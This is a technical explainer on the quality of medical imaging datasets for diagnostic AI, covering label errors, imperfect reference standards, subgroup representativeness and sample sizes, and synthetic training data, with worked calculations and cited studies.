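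More data doesn't correct systematic labelling errors. In ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, the label "emphysema" should mean a lung disease. Oakden-Rayner checked images with this label and found that 86% of them showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The labelling program had not distinguished between the two conditions. Training a model on more images labelled this way would only make it better at recognising air under the skin.

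Studies with real label errors give a rough idea of how many a model can tolerate. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) tested models that outline organs on scans, using 5,160 scans that radiologists had labelled by hand. Where fewer than about 3% of the training labels were faulty, correcting them mostly made little difference, but the models did not tolerate heavy label noise. One structure had faults in 32.4% of its labels, mostly incomplete outlines. The tolerable level for diagnosis could well be different.

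A larger test set makes the score more precise, but it doesn't reduce the effect of label errors in the same way. Even if every error is random, the score converges on the wrong value.

### How a faulty reference standard changes the score

The size of this effect can be calculated. Let *p* be the prevalence, Se and Sp the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_r and Sp_r those of the reference standard. If the model and the reference standard make their errors independently:

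apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·Se_r + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_r)] ÷ [p·Se_r + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_r)]

The denominator is the share of patients whom the reference standard classifies as ill, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share whom both the reference standard and the model classify as ill. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) uses this approach to show how far apparent scores can differ from true ones.

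Suppose 10% of 10,000 patients are ill. The model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Patients | Labelled ill | Labelled ill and flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really ill | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Really healthy | 9,000 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,350 | 855 |

The model flags 855 of the 1,350 patients labelled ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 63%, although it is really 90%. A third of these patients are actually healthy, and when the model correctly clears most of them, those results are counted as missed cases. Its apparent specificity is 89%, which is almost exactly right, because healthy people are so numerous that a few wrong labels among them have little effect on the figure.

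When a disease is uncommon, therefore, false positive labels cause most of the error in a model's apparent sensitivity. If the reference standard found every ill patient but still wrongly labelled 5% of healthy people, apparent sensitivity would rise only to 65%. If it still missed 10% of ill patients but wrongly labelled only 1% of healthy people, apparent sensitivity would rise to 83%.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same problem for labels that a language model extracts from reports. At 10% prevalence, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53% when the labels had a specificity of 90%. (The abstract gives 95%, but the results section and the formula both give 90%.) At 90% prevalence, missed cases in the labels lowered the apparent specificity instead. The researchers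 suggest instructing the language model to be strict about what counts as a positive when the finding is rare.

### When the model shares the errors of its labels

So far the errors have been independent, which makes a good model look bad. Shared errors can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the model misses the same 100 ill patients as the reference standard, and also flags all 450 healthy people whom the standard wrongly calls ill. Its true sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but it now agrees with all 1,350 "ill" labels, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%. Its apparent specificity is 95%.

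Complete overlap like this is extreme, but partial overlap is enough to mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example of a test with a true sensitivity of 80%, scored against a reference test that detects half of the ill patients and never labels a healthy patient as ill. The test's apparent sensitivity is 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the ill patients. Foody constructed a case in which a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high on a popular summary measure because 30% of the reference labels were wrong in the same way as its own answers.

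Diagnostic AI is especially prone to sharing errors with the labels used to test it. If one program extracts the labels for both the training and the test images, the model can learn the program's errors, and the test will count them as correct. Oakden-Rayner warned in 2019 that test results can then look good while the system performs poorly in the clinic. Shared errors also distort comparisons. According to simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard has a fairly small effect on the measured difference between two tests, unless only one of them shares the standard's errors. This may happen when a developer uses CheXpert's labels to compare a model trained on them with one trained on another dataset.

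So a low score against doubtful labels doesn't prove that a model is bad, and a high one doesn't prove that it is good.

### How often chest X-ray labels are wrong

Oakden-Rayner's review of ChestX-ray14 is the best-known early audit of labels. He looked at 50 images for each label and checked whether the finding was visible, first by a generous standard and then by one closer to clinical practice.

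| Label in ChestX-ray14 | Correct, generous rule | Correct, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% |

The collection's makers reported that 100% of the program's labels for an enlarged heart were correct, but they tested the program on a different data set and compared its labels with reports. The figure for pneumothorax is also misleadingly high, because 80% of those images showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. The audit used a single reader and small samples, so each percentage is uncertain by 10 points or more.

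Rafferty and Rajan's audit suggests that the labels are no better in two newer collections. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. They agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 35% and the other with only 15%. Rare and difficult diagnoses made up far more of the sample than of the full collections, so these figures can't be used as overall error rates. The radiologists also disagreed with each other about a fifth of the labels. But the written reports indicate that many of the errors came from the labelling program. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label of 70 images, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of these cases.

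Better software could fix such errors, but not differences between the report and the image. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, measured these differences separately by having people read the reports. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Of 794 findings marked as present on the images, 59% were negative in the reports. Of 618 marked as present in the reports, 40% were negative on the images.

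When a label taken from a report disagrees with one based on the image alone, the report isn't always wrong. A radiologist writing a report may know that the patient has a fever, and so can call a white area on the X-ray a consolidation. A colleague who sees only the image may just call it an "opacity". The two kinds of label measure partly different things, and a developer's choice between them can change which model scores best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of models that combine images and text by their AUROC on each kind of label for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

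### How often skin labels are wrong

Gröger and colleagues asked 933 medical crowd workers to review the Fitzpatrick17k photographs and flag diagnoses that were clearly wrong, while accepting any that were unlikely but possible. In their combined votes, the workers marked 5,346 labels, or 32%, as errors.

This number is less reliable than it looks. Three dermatologists checked a sample of 400, and their agreement on which labels were wrong was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their majority verdict matched the crowd's in 67% of cases. A photograph alone is often not enough to tell one rash from another, which affects the reviewers' judgments as much as it did the atlases' labels.

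Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) found firmer evidence of some errors in the same set. In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, they used software to look for nearly identical pictures with different diagnoses, and found 93 pairs at a strict similarity threshold and 2,498 at a looser one. If both pictures in a pair show the same patch of skin, at least one diagnosis is probably wrong or incomplete, and it doesn't take a dermatologist to spot the conflict.

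### Using several readers

The standard remedy is to have several doctors label each image without seeing the original label, the model's answer or each other's answers. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). In practice the gain is smaller, because an image that is hard for one doctor tends to be hard for the others.

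The developer also has to decide whether to show readers the patient's history. Without it, readers have to base their labels on the image, but the Cambridge study found that radiologists need information from the history to name a disease.

When readers disagree about a finding, someone has to adjudicate. Fytas and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could replace their senior radiologist in this role. When they counted a finding as present if either reader had marked it, the results closely matched the senior radiologist's decisions for both atelectasis and consolidation. Requiring both readers to mark it gave a poor match for atelectasis. Apparently, the senior radiologist usually sided with the reader who had marked the finding. Another adjudicator might not, so a developer should record the individual readings as well as the final decision.

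Agreement between readers is usually reported as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each find pneumonia on 10% of X-rays and agree on 90% of all the X-rays. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, which is only moderate despite the 90% agreement. In the Cambridge study, kappa between the two image readers ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

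Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. The same two radiologists agreed almost perfectly about which reports mentioned consolidation (kappa 0.94), but the report labels hardly agreed with the image labels (about 0.22).

Statisticians can use such figures to correct a model's score. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes a correction based on kappa, for which the study should collect several expert readings of the same images. All such corrections depend on assumptions. For example, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers patients who each have two test results and one reference result. The eight possible combinations of results are too few to estimate every unknown, so the review assumes, among other things, that the reference standard's errors are independent of the test's. This assumption is the most likely to be false if the model was trained on labels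 similar to the reference standard's.

### Programs that flag suspect labels

Having three radiologists label every image in a large collection is too expensive, so developers use programs to decide which labels a person should check. One common method is to train a model on part of the data and flag the remaining images for which it confidently predicts a different label. Another is to flag an image if the images most like it have a different label.

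These methods barely work on skin photographs. Gröger and colleagues used several programs to rank the Fitzpatrick17k labels from most to least suspicious. The best, SelfClean, had an AUROC of 0.58, and Confident Learning, a widely used method, scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. At most 35 of the 100 most suspicious labels in any program's ranking were errors, compared with about 32 expected in a random pick of 100. SelfClean was much better at finding near-duplicates, with an AUROC of 0.92. Part of the failure may be due to the reviewers' uncertainty about which labels were wrong. A more basic limitation is that a model trained on labels with a systematic error learns the error as part of the normal pattern, so it is unlikely to flag it.

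Finding labels that contradict a written report is easier. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used the language model GPT-5.4 to read 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans, and compared its answers with the existing labels for 18 abnormalities. The model's answers matched 96.4% of about 440,000 labels, leaving roughly 16,000 in dispute. Nearly a third of the disputes concerned enlarged lymph nodes (lymphadenopathy), partly because some existing labels seem to have counted any mention of a small node. Radiologists agreed with the model in 91 of the 99 lymph node disputes they reviewed and in 72 of 97 about other findings.

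That is good enough to choose what a radiologist should review, but not to overwrite labels automatically, because for findings other than lymphadenopathy the original label was right in about a quarter of the disputes. The radiologists also checked the labels against the reports rather than the scans, and the Cambridge results show that a label can match its report without matching the image.

### Relabelling the test set first

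A team with a limited budget should relabel the test set first, because a model can still learn from training labels with some random errors, but errors in the test labels distort its score. For the pneumonia model with 2,000 test patients, three readers who each spend a minute on every X-ray would need 100 hours in total. Relabelling all 10,000 patients would take 500 hours.

CheXpert similarly has 224,316 X-rays labelled by a program and a separate test set of 500 that eight radiologists labelled by consensus, according to *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020). For ChestX-ray14, *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023) lists four additional sets of labels that people made by looking at the images. The largest covers 26,684 X-rays, each marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

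Reviewers need to relabel the test images on which the model and the label disagree, and also a random sample of those on which they agree. Relabelling only the disagreements would save time, but it would miss the patients whom the model and the label both got wrong. In the example with independent errors, perfect reviewers who did this would raise the apparent sensitivity from 63% to 91%, slightly above the true 90%. In the example with fully shared errors, they would find nothing to correct, and the apparent sensitivity would stay at 100%.

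### When experts can't agree

Adding more readers doesn't always settle what the label should be. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis without seeing the existing labels. The panel put 23 of them in the doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. Agreement across the five grades was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). After discussion, the panel gave different final grades to some images that had received identical sets of individual grades.

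The choice of labels changed the result of an experiment in which 51 secondary-school students judged the same X-rays with and without help from an AI model. When the researchers scored the students' answers against the public labels, accuracy rose with AI help from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. When they used the panel's labels for the 27 X-rays it could classify, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the original gain had come from the 23 doubtful X-rays, where the AI's help moved students towards the public label. The panel's members may simply have been stricter graders, so the researchers don't claim that the panel was right and the public labels wrong.

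Leaving out doubtful cases makes a test easier, and forcing them into "ill" or "healthy" hides the experts' uncertainty. Baltay and colleagues calculated the result three ways, with the doubtful X-rays left out, counted as healthy and counted as diseased. The benefit was not significant in the main analysis under any of the three, so that conclusion did not depend on how the doubtful X-rays were handled. Developers can also record doubt when the labels are made, as in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, where the labels come from structured reports with graded findings instead of free text.

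Developers can sometimes check labels against a different kind of evidence, and whether they need to depends on what they want to claim. According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, an expert's reading of an X-ray is an adequate reference standard for the claim that a model finds dark areas on the image, but not for the claim that it detects the disease, because the expert and the model can both miss what the image doesn't show. A three-dimensional scan is more independent, but it finds only about 90% of the disease that tissue samples confirm. By the same reasoning, radiologists' readings are enough to test whether the pneumonia model finds consolidation, but testing whether it detects pneumonia requires laboratory results, a CT scan or the later course of the illness.

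## Checking that the data represent the patients

A data set with a clear origin and accurate labels can still describe the wrong patients. Representativeness is how closely the patients, equipment and disease severity in the data match those of the intended use. The same X-rays may therefore represent an intensive care unit well and an outpatient clinic badly.

### Four comparisons with the intended use

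The developer first uses the statement of intended use to describe the intended patients in numbers. Suppose the pneumonia model will help emergency doctors with adults who have a fever and a cough. Last year's records from several emergency departments will show what share of such patients were women, what share were over 80 and what share were X-rayed on each type of machine. The developer then calculates the same shares for the data set and compares the two sets of figures.

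| Comparison | What to count | A mismatch that could harm the pneumonia model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Age, sex, ancestry and, for photographs, skin tone | Hardly anyone over 80 |
| Disease severity and mimics | Early, moderate and advanced cases, and other diseases that look similar | Only obvious pneumonia, and no heart failure, which can also whiten the lungs |
| Equipment and sites | Makes of machine, fixed or portable, image processing, number of hospitals | One hospital's machines only |
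| Care setting | Screening, family doctor, emergency department or intensive care | Patients who already have breathing tubes |

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a non-binding draft, has a similar list.

Public collections differ widely even on age. People over 80 account for 0.9% of the images in ChestX-ray14 but 23% of those in PadChest, a Spanish collection, according to counts in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). If a quarter of the emergency patients are over 80, a developer could weight ChestX-ray14 to match, but would have to count each image of a person over 80 about 27 times. A quarter of the result would then be based on about 1,000 images, some of them probably of the same people.

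Taking such counts from the files is safer than relying on descriptions of them. Rafferty and Rajan write that ChestX-ray14 contains only adults, but Yang and colleagues count 5,402 images in it from patients aged 0 to 18. The developer should also check combinations of characteristics, because a data set can be half women and a quarter people over 80 yet include no women over 80.

Equipment leaves traces that people don't notice. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model that correctly identified which of four public collections an X-ray came from almost every time. Most of these collections come from a single hospital or health system. MIMIC-CXR also includes a high proportion of critically ill patients, whose X-rays often show breathing tubes and chest drains. A model can learn to treat a tube as a sign of disease, which won't help with newly arrived patients who don't have one.

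### Textbook cases and missing fields

Scraped collections tend not to match the patients in severity. A doctor writing a chapter on pneumonia may have seen 200 cases but need only one picture, and picks the one with the clearest white patch. Cases that experts never agreed on rarely appear, because the caption has to name a disease. Healthy people and common conditions that resemble the disease are also scarce, because they make less interesting illustrations. A program that gathers figures from thousands of articles therefore collects many of the cases that doctors least need help with.

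Having too many obvious cases in a test set can raise a model's score considerably. Suppose a model finds 95% of obvious cases and 60% of faint ones. If 90% of the cases in a scraped test set are obvious, the model's sensitivity there is 91.5%. In an emergency department where only 40% of cases are obvious, its sensitivity is 74%.

Faint cases are common in practice. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compared two commercial products on 1,707 X-rays from patients who had also had a CT scan. The scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 55.4% of them on the X-rays. The researchers calculated sensitivity from the visible abnormalities, which is a fair test of how well software reads X-rays. But a product that found 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have found only 44% of the total.

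The cases that software gets wrong aren't always the ones doctors find difficult. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, a 2026 study of chest CT scans from 102 patients, two AI products did worse on multiple nodules, nodules near the centre of the chest and large masses. Radiologists had trouble with faint, hazy nodules instead. A developer who asks doctors which cases are difficult may therefore leave out some that the software will get wrong.

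For many collections, the developer can't make the comparison because nobody recorded the patients' characteristics. Of the five chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, three give no information on race. Even when a collection has a field for race, it may be blank for some patients. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) reports results by sex and age for 3,263 X-ray studies but by race and ethnicity for only 2,783, and it leaves studies with incomplete demographic records out of the analysis. If hospitals record these details less often for some groups, leaving out incomplete records makes the data look more representative than they are.

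Guessing patients' missing details afterwards doesn't work well. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* (2026), an AI model and a dermatologist each assigned 129 published pictures to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from very pale to very dark. They chose the same type for 46% of the pictures. When the researchers merged the types into three groups, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.22, partly because 81% of the pictures showed light skin. Lighting and camera settings change how dark skin looks in a photograph, so if a collection has no recorded skin types, they probably can't be added reliably later.

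### Chest X-ray results by age, sex and race

Concern about unequal performance predates the current models. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) describe earlier chest X-ray classifiers that missed disease more often in underserved groups, and a kidney injury model that performed worse for women because its training data contained too few of them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how large such gaps are now, partly because they measure different things.

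Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, on image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 images from CheXpert, it did about as well overall as three radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.938 for fluid around the lung. But its rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly cleared women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than others. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

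A model for detecting obstructive lung disease, which narrows the airways, had even larger gaps. According to *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026), its sensitivity was 32 points lower in Asian than in White patients, and 46 points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at 65 to 74. Its specificity was higher in Asian patients and in the younger group. The disease was less common in both, and the model seems to have given them lower scores. With one threshold for everyone, lower scores mean more missed disease but fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off. A gap in sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that a model is worse at telling ill people from healthy ones in a particular group, but it does mean that the model misses a larger share of the ill people in that group.

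Other results are more reassuring. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports average accuracy across 26 findings of 84.9% to 86.1% for Asian, Black and White patients. Accuracy varied by 5.7 points across age groups, compared with 11.8 to 14.4 points for three human readers. But when most patients are healthy, accuracy can be high even if a model misses many cases, so these figures don't rule out gaps like those in CheXzero. *Cross-modal triage network* describes a model that grades how urgent an X-ray is. On a form of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, the model scored 0.87 for Hispanic patients and 0.96 for Asian patients, but there were only 68 Asian patients.

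The choice of measure can also create a gap between patient groups. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports differences of 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of a model's positive results are right at different thresholds. This measure tends to be higher where the disease is more common, so part of each difference may reflect differences in prevalence between the groups.

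The developer has to measure performance in each group directly and cannot rely on looking for bias inside the model. Yang and colleagues could predict from CheXzero's internal calculations whether a patient was Black, with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists looking at the same X-rays did barely better than chance. The researchers suggest that this hidden information may explain the missed diagnoses. But *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), which tested several ways of adapting another model, found that neither strong encoding of such characteristics nor high overall performance reliably predicted fair results.

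### Skin cancer results by skin tone

Dermatology has fewer subgroup figures to compare. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review of research on magnified images of the skin, found that studies rarely report sensitivity or specificity by skin type. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) lists several earlier reviews that don't discuss skin tone. Studies often omit basic results too. Of the 18 studies that Tjiu and Lu (2025) included in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, only six gave complete counts of right and wrong results.

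One exception is a 2025 test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that the chatbot's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for melanoma were significantly lower on Fitzpatrick types III to VI than on lighter skin. That chatbot is now old and was never a medical device, so the result is weak evidence about current products. The same review describes a 2021 study, best treated as historical evidence, in which models trained on lighter skin distinguished melanoma from another skin cancer better than models trained on darker skin.

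Software can be in use with little evidence of how well it works for some patients. British hospitals use a product called DERM to sort photographs of suspicious skin lesions. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) reports that in DERM's first three months at a hospital in north-west England, its sensitivity was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. But in two earlier studies of DERM, 0% and 1% of the participants had black skin, according to *Committee discussion*, a document from NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and devices.

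The company has since supplied data in which DERM missed no cancers in people with brown or black skin. NICE considered the data encouraging but too limited to be conclusive. If there had been 20 such cancers, the true miss rate could still be as high as 15%, by the rule of three.

DERM also can't assess lesions on the palms or soles. These are more common among Black and Asian patients, so the software covers a smaller share of their lesions, however accurate it is on the rest.

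### How many patients a subgroup needs

To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs about this many patients with the disease:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a study needs about 139 patients who have the disease (3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025). If 2% of patients have the disease, the study has to enrol about 6,950 consecutive patients to find that many. For the same precision in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of patients and has the same prevalence, it has to enrol about 69,500.

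If the developer stops at 6,950 patients, the subgroup will contain about 14 ill patients and the margin of error will be 16 points rather than 5. Such a study could include every group in the right proportion and still be unable to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 75% in the subgroup. Estimating the difference between two groups' sensitivities to within 5 points requires even more patients, about 277 ill patients in each group.

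Even very large studies can include too few cancers to measure sensitivity precisely in each subgroup. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, analysed records from 45,602 women at two London centres. They counted 723 women as having cancer, including those whose cancer appeared up to 39 months later, so sensitivity was only about 50%. Estimating a sensitivity of 50% to within 5 percentage points takes 385 cancers, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300. For women whose images came from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than with two human readers, but this group had only 35 cancers, so the difference amounts to two women.

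### Adding extra diseased cases

Few developers can collect data from 69,500 patients, so many add extra cases of the disease, a practice called enrichment. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026) used 1,500 X-rays from CheXpert for each of three conditions. Half showed the condition, with equal numbers of men and women. That gave 375 diseased cases of each sex, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 3 points. Differences between the sexes were mostly modest.

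Enriching a test set with ill patients always distorts the measures that depend on prevalence. Software with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 90% if half the test patients are ill, but only 16% at a prevalence of 2%. Accuracy and calibration can also shift. The developer can recalculate the predictive value with the true prevalence if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the patients the software will be used on.

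Sensitivity and specificity often don't hold when the extra cases come from somewhere else. A specialist hospital can supply plenty of diseased patients, but many will have advanced disease, which is easier to detect. If the healthy cases are volunteers, few will have the conditions that resemble the disease and cause false alarms. Statisticians call this spectrum bias. The model may also learn to recognise images from the specialist hospital's machine and treat them as a sign of disease.

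Enrichment can be unintentional. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, included only patients who had also had a CT scan, so the X-ray findings could be checked against it. Of the 940 patients, 441 had at least one of the abnormalities the software is designed to detect. The researchers warn that patients who have both scans may be sicker or more complicated than most people who have a chest X-ray.

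The least harmful method is to draw both groups from the same patient population. For example, a developer could take every confirmed case of pneumonia from three emergency departments over two years, and a random sample of everyone else who came with a cough. This preserves the mix of severity and of conditions that resemble pneumonia, but it still misses patients whose pneumonia nobody diagnosed.

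### The STANDING Together recommendations

The fullest guidance on these checks is the set of 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project on data diversity, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. In the first round, 194 of them voted on draft recommendations, and 26 people settled the final wording at a 2023 meeting. The recommendations aren't binding unless a regulator or funder adopts them.

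Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who compile data sets. Compilers should state which groups the data include, which are missing and why, who recorded each characteristic, and how many entries are "unknown" or "other". They should also describe known differences in measurement. For example, pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so a normal reading doesn't mean the same thing for every patient.

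The other eleven recommendations are for developers. Before testing, a developer should name the groups at risk of worse results, using published evidence and advice from clinicians and patients. The developer should then report performance for each group with its uncertainty, look for worse results in groups it hadn't named, and disclose any attempt to even out the results, such as using different thresholds for different groups. The recommendations don't endorse such adjustments, because researchers are still debating whether they work.

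One recommendation lets compilers publish only totals when individual details, such as a rare ethnicity, could identify patients and put them at risk. Totals are enough to compare a data set with a model's intended use, but not to test the model on each group. The recommendations also set no minimum number of patients, so a developer could follow them all and still report a result for a subgroup of 14 with a margin of error too wide to show whether the model works for them.

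A representative data set does not guarantee fair results either. Alderman and colleagues cite an older algorithm that used past spending on a patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. It underestimated illness in Black patients because less had been spent on them. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have corrected this.

### When a subgroup is thin

A developer with data from too few patients in a subgroup can collect more, narrow the intended use or state the limitation. Some developers generate synthetic images instead, but these can't show how the model performs on real patients.

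Of these, only collecting more data answers the question, and it can be very slow. According to NICE, people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the United Kingdom. At that rate, a study would need at least 27,800 skin cancers to include 139 from these groups. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer, so the study would need more than 460,000 of the roughly 720,000 referrals made nationally each year. Hospitals in countries where more patients have dark skin could supply cases much faster, but the developer would then have to check that their equipment, referral habits and types of cancer were comparable.

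Narrowing the intended use to exclude some patients is honest, and it makes sense when there is reason to expect the model to fail on them, but it also denies them any benefit. DERM's maker told NICE that clinicians are less accurate on skin lesions in Black and Asian patients, who more often end up on non-urgent waiting lists. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but if it is right, excluding these patients would leave them with the less reliable service.

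Stating a limitation is easy, but it helps only if the clinician can act on it. A warning that the model was trained on few patients with a rare form of pneumonia gives a radiologist a reason to look at the scan again. A warning that accuracy in dark skin has not been established is less useful to a nurse who has no dermatologist to ask.

NICE's *Recommendations* allow hospitals in England to use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence, but require a health professional to review the result for anyone with black or brown skin. NICE left this unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026. The arrangement lets patients with black or brown skin use the service and produces the missing data. However, the reviews take up staff time that the software was supposed to save, and they offer less protection than they seem to if clinicians really are less accurate in this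 group.

### Representative on average, wrong for one hospital

A data set can match a whole country and still be unlike any one hospital in it. Suppose a tenth of a country's chest X-rays, and a tenth of those in the data, come from old portable machines. If one hospital uses only these machines, 90% of the data are unlike its own images. Across ten equally large hospitals, a model with a sensitivity of 92% at nine and 72% at the other has an average of 90%, and the problem can't be seen from the average alone.

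Hospitals can differ by more than this. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on PadChest. On other patients from the same Spanish collection, AUROCs were between 0.92 and 0.94. They fell to between 0.81 and 0.83 on ChestX-ray14, and to between 0.48 and 0.68 on MIMIC-CXR, which is close to guessing for some of the networks. Differences in how the collections were labelled may explain some of the drop. Training on data from several hospitals should reduce the risk, but it can't cover machines and patients that none of those hospitals has.

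Local procedures can affect how many cases need further review, even when the AI's accuracy doesn't change. In the breast-screening study, the AI performed similarly at both London centres. At one centre, pairs of readers settled only the cases on which the first two readings disagreed, and replacing the second reader with AI increased the number of these cases by 142%. The other centre already sent every suspicious case to a pair of readers, and there the number sent to a pair rose by 22%.

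However, results by hospital have the same weakness as results by subgroup. If ten hospitals each test the model on 14 ill patients, and its true sensitivity is 90% everywhere, there is about a 36% chance that at least one hospital will measure a sensitivity of 71% or less. Basar and colleagues found that performance varied among four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, but they had only 21 cases of pneumothorax in total and treated the comparison as exploratory. A hospital that wants to know how the model performs on its own patients has to collect enough of them. A hospital that takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year could gather 6,950 patients in about a month, but someone would still have to establish which of them were ill.

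## Deciding whether to train on synthetic data

A developer who can't find enough images from one kind of patient can generate synthetic ones. Whether these improve the diagnostic model depends on what the generator has learned about the disease, how many real images the developer already has and how many synthetic ones are added. Results in studies from 2025 and 2026 range from gains to no clear effect to harm.

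### Ways of making a synthetic case

The simplest method for a table of patient records is resampling, which copies rows from the rarer group until the groups are the same size. It adds no new patients, and a model may simply memorise the copied ones. Interpolation creates a new row between two real ones:

new value = a + λ × (b − a)

Here *a* and *b* are the values for two similar patients with the same diagnosis, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient with pneumonia is 60 with a temperature of 38.0 °C, and the other is 80 with a temperature of 39.0 °C. If λ is 0.25, the synthetic patient is 65 with a temperature of 38.25 °C. This method can't produce anyone over 80 from these two patients. It also fails for categories, such as male and female, that have no values between them.

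Images need a more complicated generator. An adversarial network consists of two neural networks, one that turns random numbers into an image and one that scores how likely an image is to be real. Training adjusts the scoring network to separate real images from generated ones, and the image-making network to get higher scores. The generated images can be sharp, but the image-making network may end up producing only a few kinds of image that score well.

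A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The training program adds random noise to real X-rays, a little at a time, until only noise is left, and the network learns to estimate the noise at each stage. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts the network's estimate over many steps. If the training images had captions, the user can steer the result by describing the patient. RoentGen-v2, which generates chest X-rays, is a diffusion model.

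A developer can prompt a general-purpose image generator for synthetic images without training it first. Peng and colleagues asked Nano Banana for chest X-rays in batches of ten, either healthy or with pneumonia, from people who varied in sex, age, height and weight. They labelled each image with the condition requested in the prompt. No doctor had made a diagnosis, so the label is wrong whenever the image doesn't show that condition.

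Simulation starts from anatomy instead. FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes how the agency's scientists combine digital models of the body with digital copies of scanners to calculate the resulting images. If they place a tumour in a digital breast, they know exactly where it is, so the label is certain.

### What a generator can't know

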